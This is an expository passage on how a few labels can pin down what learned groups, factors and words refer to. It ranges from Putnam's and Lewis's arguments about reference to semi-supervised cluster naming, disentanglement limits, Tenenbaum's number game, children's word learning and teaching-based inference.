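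Sometimes the similarity structure is too coarse for matching individual items without labels. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared the similarities between pictures of materials when people judged them by eye and when they described them in words. The two sets of similarities matched by category but not picture by picture.

### Putnam's argument about words

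The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that structure cannot settle what any word refers to. Suppose we rearrange all the things in the world on paper, in any way, and let each word refer to whatever took the place of what it ordinarily refers to. If a cat called Nana and a cherry swap places, "Nana" now refers to the cherry, and "cat" applies to the cherry and to whatever took the other cats' places. "Nana is a cat" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before. *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes Putnam's own example, in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world. He chose the definitions so that "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world.

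Putnam's argument goes further than the theorem about colours. The ring has only 18 equivalent matchings because "difference" means the same in both tables. Putnam also allows the meaning of relation words such as "on" to change, so every rearrangement counts as a symmetry, as with the nine interchangeable items.

A natural answer is that something outside the sentences ties words to things. For example, "cat" refers to whatever causes people to use it. Putnam replied that this answer is "just more theory", because it is itself made of words, which anyone can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought that this reply confused two requirements. A constraint on reference requires that the words actually stand in the right relation to the things, rather than that some sentence about causes come out true under an interpretation.

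David Lewis preferred a constraint based on naturalness to a causal one. He held that some classes of things are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are more *eligible* for words to refer to. Green things form a more natural class than "grue" things (in one common definition, those that are green if first examined before a certain date and otherwise blue), and both are far more natural than an arbitrary collection. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making what we say true with giving our words natural referents. In the colour problem, a prior could play a similar role by favouring some matchings over others with the same score. But for Lewis the preference comes from the world, not the speaker, because a preference that speakers merely stated would just be more theory to interpret.

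Putnam called these privileged classes "spooky". Bas van Fraassen argued in 1997 that the paradox disappears without them once we consider who uses a language and how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam later gave up his conclusion that a theory ideal by every test could not be false. The logic of the rearrangement still holds, so we still need to explain what rules it out.

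Lewis did not expect naturalness to exclude every rival. In an example from W. V. O. Quine, a word that seems to mean "rabbit" might instead mean "undetached rabbit part". Lewis thought such parts were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

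## Naming groups that were found without labels

In the colour experiments, a computer matched two sets of ratings that covered the same colours. More often, a learner has one large collection of examples and a short list of names that people want it to use. It can sort the examples by similarity, perhaps putting handwritten digits into ten groups, but nothing in the group of sevens shows that people call them "seven". *Semi-supervised learning* combines unlabelled data with a small number of labels. If the groups match the classes people have in mind, the remaining rival concepts differ only in which name goes with which group. Two names can be assigned to two groups in two ways, and ten names to ten groups in 10!, or more than three million, ways.

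### Two groups and two possible namings

Suppose a sorting machine has weighed a huge number of apples of two varieties. The weights form two overlapping humps whose shapes and sizes are known exactly, but it is not known which variety is heavier. Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover analysed this situation in *On the Exponential Value of Labeled Samples* (1995) and showed that the error from matching the varieties to the wrong humps falls exponentially with the number of labelled apples.

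Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Semi-Supervised Learning with Nonparametric Mixture Models* that the problem is a simple test between two hypotheses. Let f and g be the two distributions of weights, and let η be the share of apples that come from f. Under the first hypothesis, f is variety 1 and g is variety 2. Under the second, f is variety 2 and g is variety 1. Suppose a random apple weighs x and a person labels it "variety 1". The probability density of this result is P₁ = ηf(x) under the first hypothesis and P₂ = (1 − η)g(x) under the second. For the label "variety 2", the two expressions are swapped. The machine multiplies the ratios P₂/P₁ for all the labelled apples and adopts the second hypothesis if the product is greater than 1.

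Suppose the first hypothesis is true. The machine can go wrong only if the product reaches 1, and then its square root reaches 1 too. The probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 is never more than its average. For one random labelled apple, the average of √(P₂/P₁) is the sum of √(P₁P₂) over all weights and both names. The apples are independent, so these averages multiply, and the probability of a wrong naming after n labels is at most

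[2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(f(x)g(x)) dx]ⁿ = e^(−αn), where α = −ln [2√(η(1 − η)) ∫ √(f(x)g(x)) dx].

Castelli and Cover proved that α is the true exponent, so in the long run the error falls no faster than this. The integral measures how much the humps overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap, in which case one label is enough to name both groups. The factor 2√(η(1 − η)) is 1 for groups of equal size and 0.6 if one group holds 90% of the apples. Unequal groups are easier to name because random labels also show which name is more common.

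Suppose the scale shows only "light" or "heavy". One variety comes out light 90% of the time, the other comes out heavy 90% of the time, and both are equally common. Each label points to the right naming with probability 0.90. A majority vote gives the right naming with probability 0.972 for three labels and 0.991 for five. Two labels are no better than one, because the machine has to guess when they disagree. The expression in square brackets is 0.6 here, so once there are many labels, each further pair cuts the probability of a wrong naming to about 0.6² = 36% of its previous value.

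Even with the right names, the machine misclassifies one apple in ten, because the scale is only 90% reliable. The machine's total error is 50% without labels, 18% with one, 12.2% with three and 10.7% with five. More labels bring the error closer to 10% but never below it.

A well-chosen apple is worth more than a random one. Suppose the scale shows exact weights, and the humps are bell curves of equal size and width whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. A label on an apple at the centre of its hump points to the right naming 88% of the time. One standard deviation further out, away from the other hump, the figure is 98%. An apple exactly halfway between the humps reveals nothing about the names. Learners that want to refine a boundary often ask about the examples nearest to it, but those are the worst ones for naming. (Methods that look for a language model's representation of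 truth without labels end with the same two-way choice, between "true" and "false".)

Missing labels can also help locate the boundary between two groups. *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies two groups of measurements, such as waiting times, in which people more often leave an example unlabelled when it could belong to either group. In some cases, knowing which examples were left unlabelled helps more than having their labels would have. But in this model the chance that a label is missing depends on how doubtful the example is, not on which group is likelier, so the missing labels can't show which name belongs to which side of the boundary.

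### Ten groups

Ten perfectly separated groups need nine targeted labels, because the tenth group's name follows by elimination. The ten digits with no other rules needed nine for the same reason. Random labeling takes more, because labels often fall in groups that already have names. When k groups are still unnamed, a random label falls in one of them with probability k/10, so naming the next group takes 10/k labels on average. Naming nine groups takes 10/10 + 10/9 + … + 10/2 ≈ 19 random labels on average. Naming all ten without elimination would take about 29.

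Labeling random examples until every group has a name is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which somebody buys random packets until they have every card in a set. For K groups of equal size, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K. Rare groups increase that number. If two of ten groups each hold 1% of the examples, the learner must find at least one of them, which alone takes 50 random labels on average.

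Dan and colleagues extended the analysis to groups that overlap and that the learner knows only approximately. They compared two ways of naming the groups. *Majority vote* gives each group the most common label among its labelled examples, and it fails if there is no majority. *Maximum likelihood* names all the groups together, using the assignment that makes the labelled examples most probable. Labels on examples typical of their group count for more than labels on borderline ones. A standard matching algorithm finds the best assignment without trying all K! possibilities.

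In both cases, the number of labels that guarantees success grows roughly as K log K, but the constants are large. Suppose that 90% of the examples in each of ten groups belong to the right class and the other 10% belong to a single wrong class. The theorem for majority vote requires at least 59 labels in every group, or 590 in all, to guarantee a 95% chance of naming the groups correctly.

Far fewer labels were enough in the experiments. Using maximum likelihood, Dan and colleagues named the groups almost perfectly with fewer than 20 random labels on most of their artificial data and fewer than 40 on the MNIST digits. Sixteen overlapping groups were the hardest case, and only maximum likelihood named them all correctly more than half of the time. The digit experiment tested only the naming, because the researchers had used labelled digits to build the ten groups. In one version, they deliberately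 mislabelled 10% of those digits, which made the groups slightly wrong. Accuracy then levelled off at about 96%, however many labels they used for naming.

### Factors that can be rotated into one another

Many properties, such as size, hue and the direction of light, vary by degree instead of falling into groups. Researchers call them *factors of variation*, and they call a representation *disentangled* if each factor has its own coordinate. If a learner could find these coordinates in unlabelled pictures, people would only have to name them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding them is impossible without assumptions about both the data and the learner.

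Their proof starts from independent factors and builds a different set that fits the same pictures. Take size and hue:

1. Replace each value by its percentile, so that both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 100.
2. Replace each percentile by the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The 50th percentile becomes 0 and the 84th becomes about 1. Plotted against each other, the two factors now form a round cloud.
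3. Rotate the cloud, for example by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and are also independent, but each mixes size and hue. An object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for hue is at the 76th percentile on both new factors. If only its hue rises to the 84th percentile, the first new factor falls to the 50th and the second rises to the 92nd. A program that draws pictures from size and hue can draw exactly the same pictures from the new factors if it first converts them back. Nobody can therefore tell from unlabelled pictures which pair is intended. The rotations are symmetries, like those of the ring of colours, but there are infinitely many of them.

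A few exact labels would fix the angle if every alternative representation rotated the whole cloud by the same amount. But the angle can also vary with distance from the centre without changing the distribution. For any finite set of labelled examples, this rotation can be zero at their distances and large everywhere else. Labels can therefore single out the intended factors only for a learner already biased toward simpler representations.

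Existing methods do have such preferences, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether these were good enough. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings of each, fifty random seeds and seven sets of simple pictures. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well a model separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. No measure computed without labels reliably identified the good models. Settings that did best on one set of pictures and one measure of success matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials with a different set and measure.

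### What a hundred labelled pictures achieved

A follow-up paper, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019), added labels for 100 or 1,000 pictures. Each labelled picture usually came with the value of every factor. One of the four data sets, dSprites, has five factors (shape, size, orientation and two coordinates for position), so labelling 100 pictures takes 500 values. These values came from the programs that drew the pictures, not from people.

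The researchers first used the labels only to choose among models trained without them. They trained the models in batches of 36 (six settings with six seeds each) and scored each model on the labelled pictures. With two of the three scores they tried, 100 pictures were enough to rank the models much as a test with 10,000 pictures did. Choosing one of 36 models takes little more than five bits of information in principle, but the labels don't rule models out one by one, because every model separates the factors to some degree and the scores only estimate how well.

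Training on 90 of the 100 labelled pictures and using the other 10 to choose among the resulting models worked better than using the labels only for selection in 70.5% of trials. Networks trained on the labelled pictures alone did worse than either method, so the labels and the unlabelled pictures both helped.

The researchers also made the labels worse to imitate hurried human labelling. Training on the labels still did better in 64.8% of trials when each factor could take at most five values, and in 67.5% when every value had a 10% chance of being random. When only two factors had labels, it did better in exactly half of trials with 100 pictures and in 62.6% with 1,000. The researchers advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

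Finding the factors may not reduce the number of labels needed later. In the 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable connection between how well a model separated the factors and how many labelled examples it needed for a new task. However, few of those models separated the factors well, so better ones might still need fewer labels.

### Matching learned variables to human concepts

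Additional information about the data can rule out the rotations. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, use differences between classes. Pictures of sharks and turtles both involve the ocean, but only sharks have sleek bodies and only turtles have shells. If the classes differ in enough ways, a learner can recover each concept that depends on the class, but not the concepts' order or scale. Its third variable might track shells, for example, but the learner wouldn't know that people call this property "shell" or which values count as large.

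Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, add a second step to such methods. A first program learns d variables from data without concept labels, for example from how scenes change over time. A second program then uses a few labelled examples to match these variables to d human concepts. If each concept corresponds to exactly one variable, there are d! possible matchings, and the scale of each variable is also unknown.

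For each concept, the second program fits a formula that predicts people's labels from all the learned variables, with a penalty for every variable the formula uses. The penalty removes most variables from the formula, and the program records how heavily the formula relies on each of the rest. It then matches each concept to a different variable, choosing the matching with the greatest total reliance.

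Fokkema and colleagues prove that the matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labelled examples n is somewhat more than

256c²(σ/β)² [p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)].

Here β is the strength of the weakest link between a concept and its variable, σ is the amount of noise in the labels, and p is the number of terms the formula may use for each variable. The constant c is close to 1 if the learned variables are nearly uncorrelated and grows as their correlations increase. For ten concepts with straight-line formulas (p = 1), uncorrelated variables, noise one tenth as large as the signal, and δ = 0.05, 128 labelled examples are enough. For a hundred concepts, this rises only to 179, because the number of concepts, d, appears only inside a logarithm. But each example needs a judgement about every concept, so the number of judgements rises from 1,280 to 17,900.

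The researchers compared their method with a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts human concepts and then bases its answer only on them. It normally learns the concepts entirely from labels. The table gives the accuracy of the final yes-or-no answers for one version of the matching method. The number of examples includes those set aside for testing.

| Labelled examples | Artificial time series, matching | Artificial time series, bottleneck | Rendered images, matching | Rendered images, bottleneck |
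|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 60% | 74% | 57% |
| 100 | 83% | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 73% | 82% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 88% | 83% | 78% |

On the time series, the bottleneck model overtakes the matching method once labels are plentiful, because it doesn't depend on variables that another program learned imperfectly. On the images, it performs worse at every number of labels tested. But the table may understate the labelling that images require, because the researchers also used true values to group the 32 numbers that the first program produced for each image. They grouped them by testing how well each number predicted the true properties of the scene.

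The proof also requires very low correlations between the learned variables, below about 0.07 in the simplest case, although the method worked in experiments with much stronger correlations. A more serious limitation, which Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that human concepts match the variables that generated the data. A concept such as "untidy" may depend on many of these variables.

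In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) look only for the concepts people care about, rather than every variable behind the data. They treat a simple concept, such as redness, as a direction in the space of representations. The learner receives an unfiltered data set and others that people have filtered by concept, for example one containing mostly dark red objects. Under mild assumptions, n simple concepts require only n + 2 data sets, so five are enough for redness, size and brightness. Recovering the whole representation would usually take about as many data sets as it has dimensions, which may be far more. The scale and zero point of each concept remain unknown. The number of data sets isn't the number of labels, because somebody has to judge which pictures belong in each data set.

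### When the groups are not the intended ones

A few labels are enough for naming only if the groups in the data match the classes that people have in mind. Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, show what happens if a learner doesn't assume any such connection. Let θ describe which examples occur and φ describe how people label them. After labelled examples X with labels Y, and further unlabelled examples Xᵐ, Bayes' rule gives

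p(φ, θ | data) ∝ p(φ, θ) p(Y | X, φ) p(X | θ) p(Xᵐ | θ).

If φ and θ are independent under the learner's prior, then p(φ, θ) = p(φ)p(θ), and the right-hand side splits into one part with only φ and another with only θ. The unlabelled examples appear only in the second part, so they don't affect how the learner labels anything. The apple machine could use its unlabelled apples because it assumed that each variety forms one hump.

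Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, reached a similar conclusion without priors. They found, roughly, that unlabelled data cannot reduce the number of labels needed to guarantee success unless the learner makes very strong assumptions about how the labels relate to the data. For simple rules about a single number, they proved that even complete knowledge of a smooth data distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two.

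A rule of the form "yes above some threshold" shows why. After people label some random examples, the threshold must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". A learner that knows the distribution can place its own threshold so that half of the examples in this gap fall on each side, which halves the largest possible error. But this knowledge doesn't narrow the gap, because the distribution doesn't show where people put the threshold.

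Other researchers are more optimistic. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, identified large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning clearly outperforms learning from labels alone. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, accepted that assuming some compatibility between the data and the intended concept can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but disputed the widespread belief that unlabeled data helps only marginally without it. In 2019, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, still considered the conditions for an improvement not fully understood.

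Ben-David and colleagues show that common methods can go wrong even when it is correct to assume that the data consists of two single-peaked groups, each with its own label. For instance, many methods draw the boundary where examples are sparsest. If one group is narrow and the other wide, that point generally differs from the point where both classes are equally likely.

A mismatch between groups and classes does little harm if the learner has only split a class in two. Some people write a 7 with a bar through it, for example, so a learner may find eleven groups of digits instead of ten. People can give both groups of 7s the same name, but they can no longer name the last group by elimination, so all eleven may need a label. Groups that mix classes are a worse problem. If a fifth of each group belongs to a different class from the rest, even the best naming leaves an error of 20%, and more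 labels won't reduce it unless the learner redraws the groups.

A learner can detect such a mismatch by asking for more labels than the naming requires. Two different labels within one group mean that the group is mixed or that somebody made a mistake, and a group without a majority label is a clear warning. To check the overall result, people can label randomly chosen examples and compare their labels with the learner's answers. As with the pictures that separated "red" from "square", if the learner is wrong on one example in twenty, 59 random examples have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. This number doesn't depend on how many groups there are, but for ten well-separated groups, it is more than six times the nine labels needed to name them.

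The check covers only examples like those in the collection. If the collection contains only red squares and blue circles, all 59 labels will match the learner's classifications, but the learner may still classify a blue square as a circle.

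## People learning number rules and new words from a few examples

Children learn many words from a few examples, although any set of examples fits infinitely many meanings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in 1955 with "grue" (green if first examined before some future date, otherwise blue). Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words differ only for emeralds first examined after that date, so no label people collect today can distinguish them. Lewis later counted "grue" as less natural than "green".

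Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" applies to things that are blue if first examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then need the date to define "green", since a green thing is grue if first examined before it and bleen otherwise. The date is therefore not a good reason to reject "grue". Goodman's answer was to appeal to a prior: we prefer "green" because people have based predictions on it far more often.

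Quine's rabbit example, from 1960, is harder still. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is one there is also the other, so pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" will never show which meaning is right. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one would help only after the linguist had translated "same", and Quine thought that "same" could always be translated in a way that made the answers fit either meaning.

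*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears the word "dog" applied to a Dalmatian called Max. The word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. It could even mean anything that is either a dog first observed before next Monday or a cat first observed later. Yet two- and three-year-olds are remarkably good at working out roughly what a word covers, often without being told what it doesn't cover.

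### The number game

Numbers make the problem easier to study because a researcher can list the plausible competing concepts. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. They saw one or four random numbers that the program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

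After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0, even though the examples also fit "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80".

Tenenbaum explains the change with the *size principle*. Suppose the program's rule h accepts |h| numbers and the examples are random draws from them. Each draw produces a given number with probability 1/|h|, so the probability of a particular series of n examples is 1/|h|ⁿ if h accepts them all, and 0 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of h after seeing the examples X is

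p(h | X) ∝ p(h) / |h|ⁿ,

where p(h) is the prior. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. The number 16 therefore has probability 1/50 under the first rule and 1/6 under the second, which favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, before priors. If the program accepted all even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for the first four to be powers of two.

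In the halving argument, a label helps only by excluding rival rules. Here none of the four examples excludes either rule, but each multiplies the odds of one rule over the other by more than eight, which is slightly more than the effect of three halvings.

The first example, 16, favoured powers of two over even numbers by 8 to 1, but people did not settle on powers of two at once because other rules also fit. There are only three powers of four (4, 16 and 64), so 16 alone favours them over powers of two by 2 to 1. Square numbers, multiples of eight, numbers ending in 6 and short intervals around 16 are serious competitors too. In Tenenbaum's model, the rating for a new number is the total probability of all the rules that include it. Many of the likely rules include 8 and few include 87, which produces the gentle slope in people's ratings. The later example 2 then rules out powers of four,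 squares, multiples of eight and numbers ending in 6.

Four examples don't always produce a sharp rule. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, people accepted nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the examples. The interval from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the one from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the examples favour the first by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, and they support many other intervals about as strongly.

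The full model contained 5,083 rules (5,050 intervals and 33 mathematical properties) and accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always used the smallest rule that fitted accounted for 47%. The study had only eight participants, and Tenenbaum chose the list of rules himself, but the differences between the versions are large.

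### What the size principle takes for granted

The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and asks the program about each, both rules predict a "yes" for 16, 8, 2 and 64 with certainty, so the odds between them don't change, however many powers of two the person tries. Four examples drawn from the concept can therefore be far more informative than four "yes" labels on examples from a general collection. People who label training data usually supply the second kind, because someone else has picked the pictures.

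The principle also needs a prior. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only 2, 8, 16 and 64, so the four examples favour it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People ignore the rule with exceptions because they find it implausible before seeing any examples. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who found every possible set equally plausible beforehand would never generalise, like the learner without assumptions in Mitchell's chapter.

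The size principle also doesn't solve Goodman's problem. A rule that accepts powers of two until next Monday and multiples of ten from then on accepts the same numbers today as the plain powers-of-two rule, so today's examples have the same probability under both. Tenenbaum's model excludes such rules by leaving them out of its list of hypotheses. The model shows how much four examples can narrow the choice once a prior has reduced the candidates to a few thousand, but it doesn't explain where that prior comes from.

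Psychologists have proposed several restrictions on what children take a new word to mean. One is that children expect a new noun to refer to a whole object, which would exclude "undetached rabbit part". Xu and Tenenbaum cite an experiment in which three-year-olds took a new word to name an object rather than a conspicuous part of it. Another proposed restriction is that nouns name kinds in a hierarchy, such as Dalmatians, dogs and animals, which would exclude dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. But Max is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal, so a child who accepts both restrictions still has to choose among these three meanings.

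### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people use coincidences to make this choice. In their first experiment, 22 students helped Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. The students saw photographs of either one or three objects with a new name, such as "fep", and chose the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples could be three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog, or three different animals, with matching sets for vegetables and vehicles.

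The researchers then ran two experiments with three- and four-year-olds, using toys. In the second, with 36 children, they labelled one toy three times in the one-example condition and each of three toys once in the three-example condition, so both conditions had the same number of labels. The table shows the percentage of test objects that people accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles, with dogs used as the example in the descriptions.

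| Examples of the new word | Adults, other kinds of dog | Adults, other animals | Children, other kinds of dog | Children, other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Seeing three Dalmatians instead of one cut adults' acceptance of other dogs from 76% to 16%, even though the two extra examples ruled out no meaning that the first had left open. The size principle predicts a change of this kind. If there were only twice as many dogs as Dalmatians, as in the test pictures, one example would favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 2 to 1, and three would favour it by 8 to 1. The real ratio of dogs to Dalmatians is much larger.

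The children's results also show that the number of labels can be misleading. Children were fairly willing to extend a word to other breeds when one toy was labeled three times, but not when three similar toys were each labeled once. A program that only tracked how often a word occurred together with the features of a dog would treat these cases the same.

Adults were much more likely than children to extend a word from one dog to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that this preference may be learned through years of experience with words. If so, adults can manage with a single label partly because they have already learned from many others. The experiments used familiar kinds of object, so the children may have been translating the new words into ones they already knew. Xu and Tenenbaum think this is unlikely, because many children of that age don't know the word "vegetable" or "vehicle".

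### Examples that a teacher chose

A person who wants to explain a word does not usually draw examples at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who picks examples according to what the learner will conclude from them, and a learner who knows this. Let h be the concept and d the examples. Then

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner infers h | d), and

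P(learner infers h | d) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) × P(h).

Each line depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner should infer, use that to improve the teacher's choice, and repeat until nothing changes.

A small game with three squares in a row shows the effect. The concept is any unbroken run of one or more squares, so there are six possible concepts. The teacher may label two squares. Suppose the teacher labels the left square "yes" and the right one "no". The concept could be the left square alone or the left and middle squares together. If the teacher had picked the squares at random, these two concepts would be equally likely.

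Now suppose the teacher picked the labels to help the learner. To teach "left square alone", the teacher could have said "yes" for the left and "no" for the middle, or "no" for both the middle and the right. Either pair would have identified the concept with certainty, while the labels actually given succeed half of the time. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these chances (1, 1 and ½) would give the actual labels one time in five. To teach "left and middle", each of the three possible pairs of labels leaves two concepts, so all three are equally helpful and the teacher would give the actual labels one time in three. The probability of "left and middle" is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5) = 5/8. Further rounds of the same reasoning bring this probability closer and closer to 1.

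In a larger version, the concept is a rectangle on a board. A learner needs six labels to be certain of the rectangle: two "yes" labels at opposite corners and a "no" just outside each of the four sides. The teaching dimension is a count of this kind. But a learner who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two "yes" labels alone, by assuming they mark opposite corners.

People do much the same. When 18 students acted as teachers with two labels each, they strongly preferred to put "yes" examples in the rectangle's corners and "no" examples just outside it. Other students, who believed that a teacher had picked two "yes" points, drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

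### Mistaking chance for teaching

Examples carry this extra information only if someone chose them to teach. A learner who wrongly assumes they were chosen that way may do worse than one who expects no help. In another experiment, Shafto and colleagues used "widgets", lines from 8 to 22 millimetres long, mostly near the middle of that range. People asked to teach the range with three widgets often picked a short, a medium and a long one, whereas three widgets picked at random tend to be closer in length.

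The researchers then showed 84 learners three widgets each. Some learners saw widgets that a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones, and some in each group were misinformed about how the widgets had been chosen. Those who saw random widgets but believed that a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range of new lines, presumably because they reasoned that a teacher would have shown them the extremes. Learners who saw a teacher's widgets but believed they were random accepted the widest range.

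Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse for a robot that learns a goal by watching a person: assuming the person is teaching when they aren't, or assuming they aren't when they are. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that walking on the grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. Someone who is just walking to a destination takes the pavement half of the time if grass is allowed, and always if it isn't. A robot that assumes the person is just walking therefore raises its probability that grass is forbidden to 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3. Someone who wanted to teach the robot would have walked on the grass if it was allowed, so a robot that assumes teaching concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking, that conclusion may be wrong, and the robot is too certain to correct it.

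They prove that this direction of error is never the better one. Let H₀ be a person who just acts and H₁ one who teaches. Let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that respond best to each, and let U be how well the pair does. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first step holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle step holds because the teacher adapts to R₀ and, by assumption, does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. In the second pair in the chain, the robot doesn't recognize that the human is teaching, and in the last pair it assumes the human is teaching when they aren't.

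Milli and Dragan checked this on data from sixty people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player points, which gives eight possible goals. Some participants only wanted to earn points, and others knew that a learner would study their path. As the proof predicts, a robot that wrongly assumed people were teaching did worse than one that wrongly assumed they were not. More surprisingly, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

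One reason is that people differ. Only 70% of those asked to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone just collecting points. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed it was being taught fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. That drop is too small to explain the result, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. A designer who relies on labellers to choose helpful examples can use fewer labels, but needs an accurate account of how they choose.

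### More concepts than examples

Teachers can also convey more with each example by using a *graded label*, which states how far the example belongs to each of several classes. Suppose a small creature is labeled "60% A, 40% B" and a large one "40% B, 60% C". A learner who weights the labels by closeness will give a creature halfway between them 30% A, 40% B and 30% C, and so call it a B. The learner has then learned three classes from two examples, even though neither is a typical B.

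People can learn more concepts than they see examples. *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, by Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues, cites an experiment in which participants learned three categories from two examples with graded labels. In a later experiment, people learned 22 concepts from four examples. But people often find graded labels counter-intuitive, and the second experiment also relied on statements such as "this creature is 20% tall", which require a teacher to measure the percentage and a learner to interpret it.

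Their 2025 experiment therefore used only yes-or-no labels. Participants saw four drawings of aliens and learned eight invented words, each for a feature such as a round body or a dashed left antenna. With k drawings, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of yes-or-no labels. A pattern and its opposite mark the same contrast, such as dashed versus solid, and a learner who doesn't know which of the two a word means can't tell the patterns apart. So k drawings can teach at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ features. Four drawings can teach eight features, which can combine to make 2⁸ = 256 different aliens.

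The 48 people who studied the words one at a time worked out 65% of the meanings. They then labelled new aliens and got all eight words right for 40% of them, compared with the 1 in 256 expected from guessing. A second group saw the same drawings and descriptions but didn't study the words one at a time, and got all eight words right for 20% of the aliens.

However, "four examples" understates the number of labels. Each drawing came with a judgement about each of eight words, so there were 32 yes-or-no labels. If people only had to match eight known features to the eight words, there would be 8! = 40,320 possibilities, and the halving bound would be 16 labels. A person who knows the eight words also doesn't need to learn the 256 aliens separately. Graded labels raise the same counting problem, because one label contains several judgements.

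One word, "yolm", applied to all four aliens, so the labels gave no contrast and the word could have meant "alien". Yet 23 of the 48 people correctly took it to mean that the tip of the right antenna was solid. The researchers suggest that these people expected the word to resemble the others and to be worth teaching. The other seven words covered the body's shape and filling, the lines of all three antennas, and the tips of two of them, so the tip of the right antenna was an obvious gap.

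### Why one or five pictures can be enough for a network

Neural networks can also learn a new visual category from very few labelled pictures if they have already learned others. As in the prototype method for digits, the network turns each picture into a point, and the points for one concept form a cloud, called a *concept manifold*. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) propose in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* that a concept can be learned from a few examples if its cloud is tightly bounded.

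In Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, the learning rule averages each concept's labelled examples to form a prototype, then assigns a new picture to the concept with the nearest prototype. The theory predicts the error from the radius of the concepts' clouds, the number of dimensions they spread over, the distance between their centres, and how closely their spread lines up with the direction between the centres.

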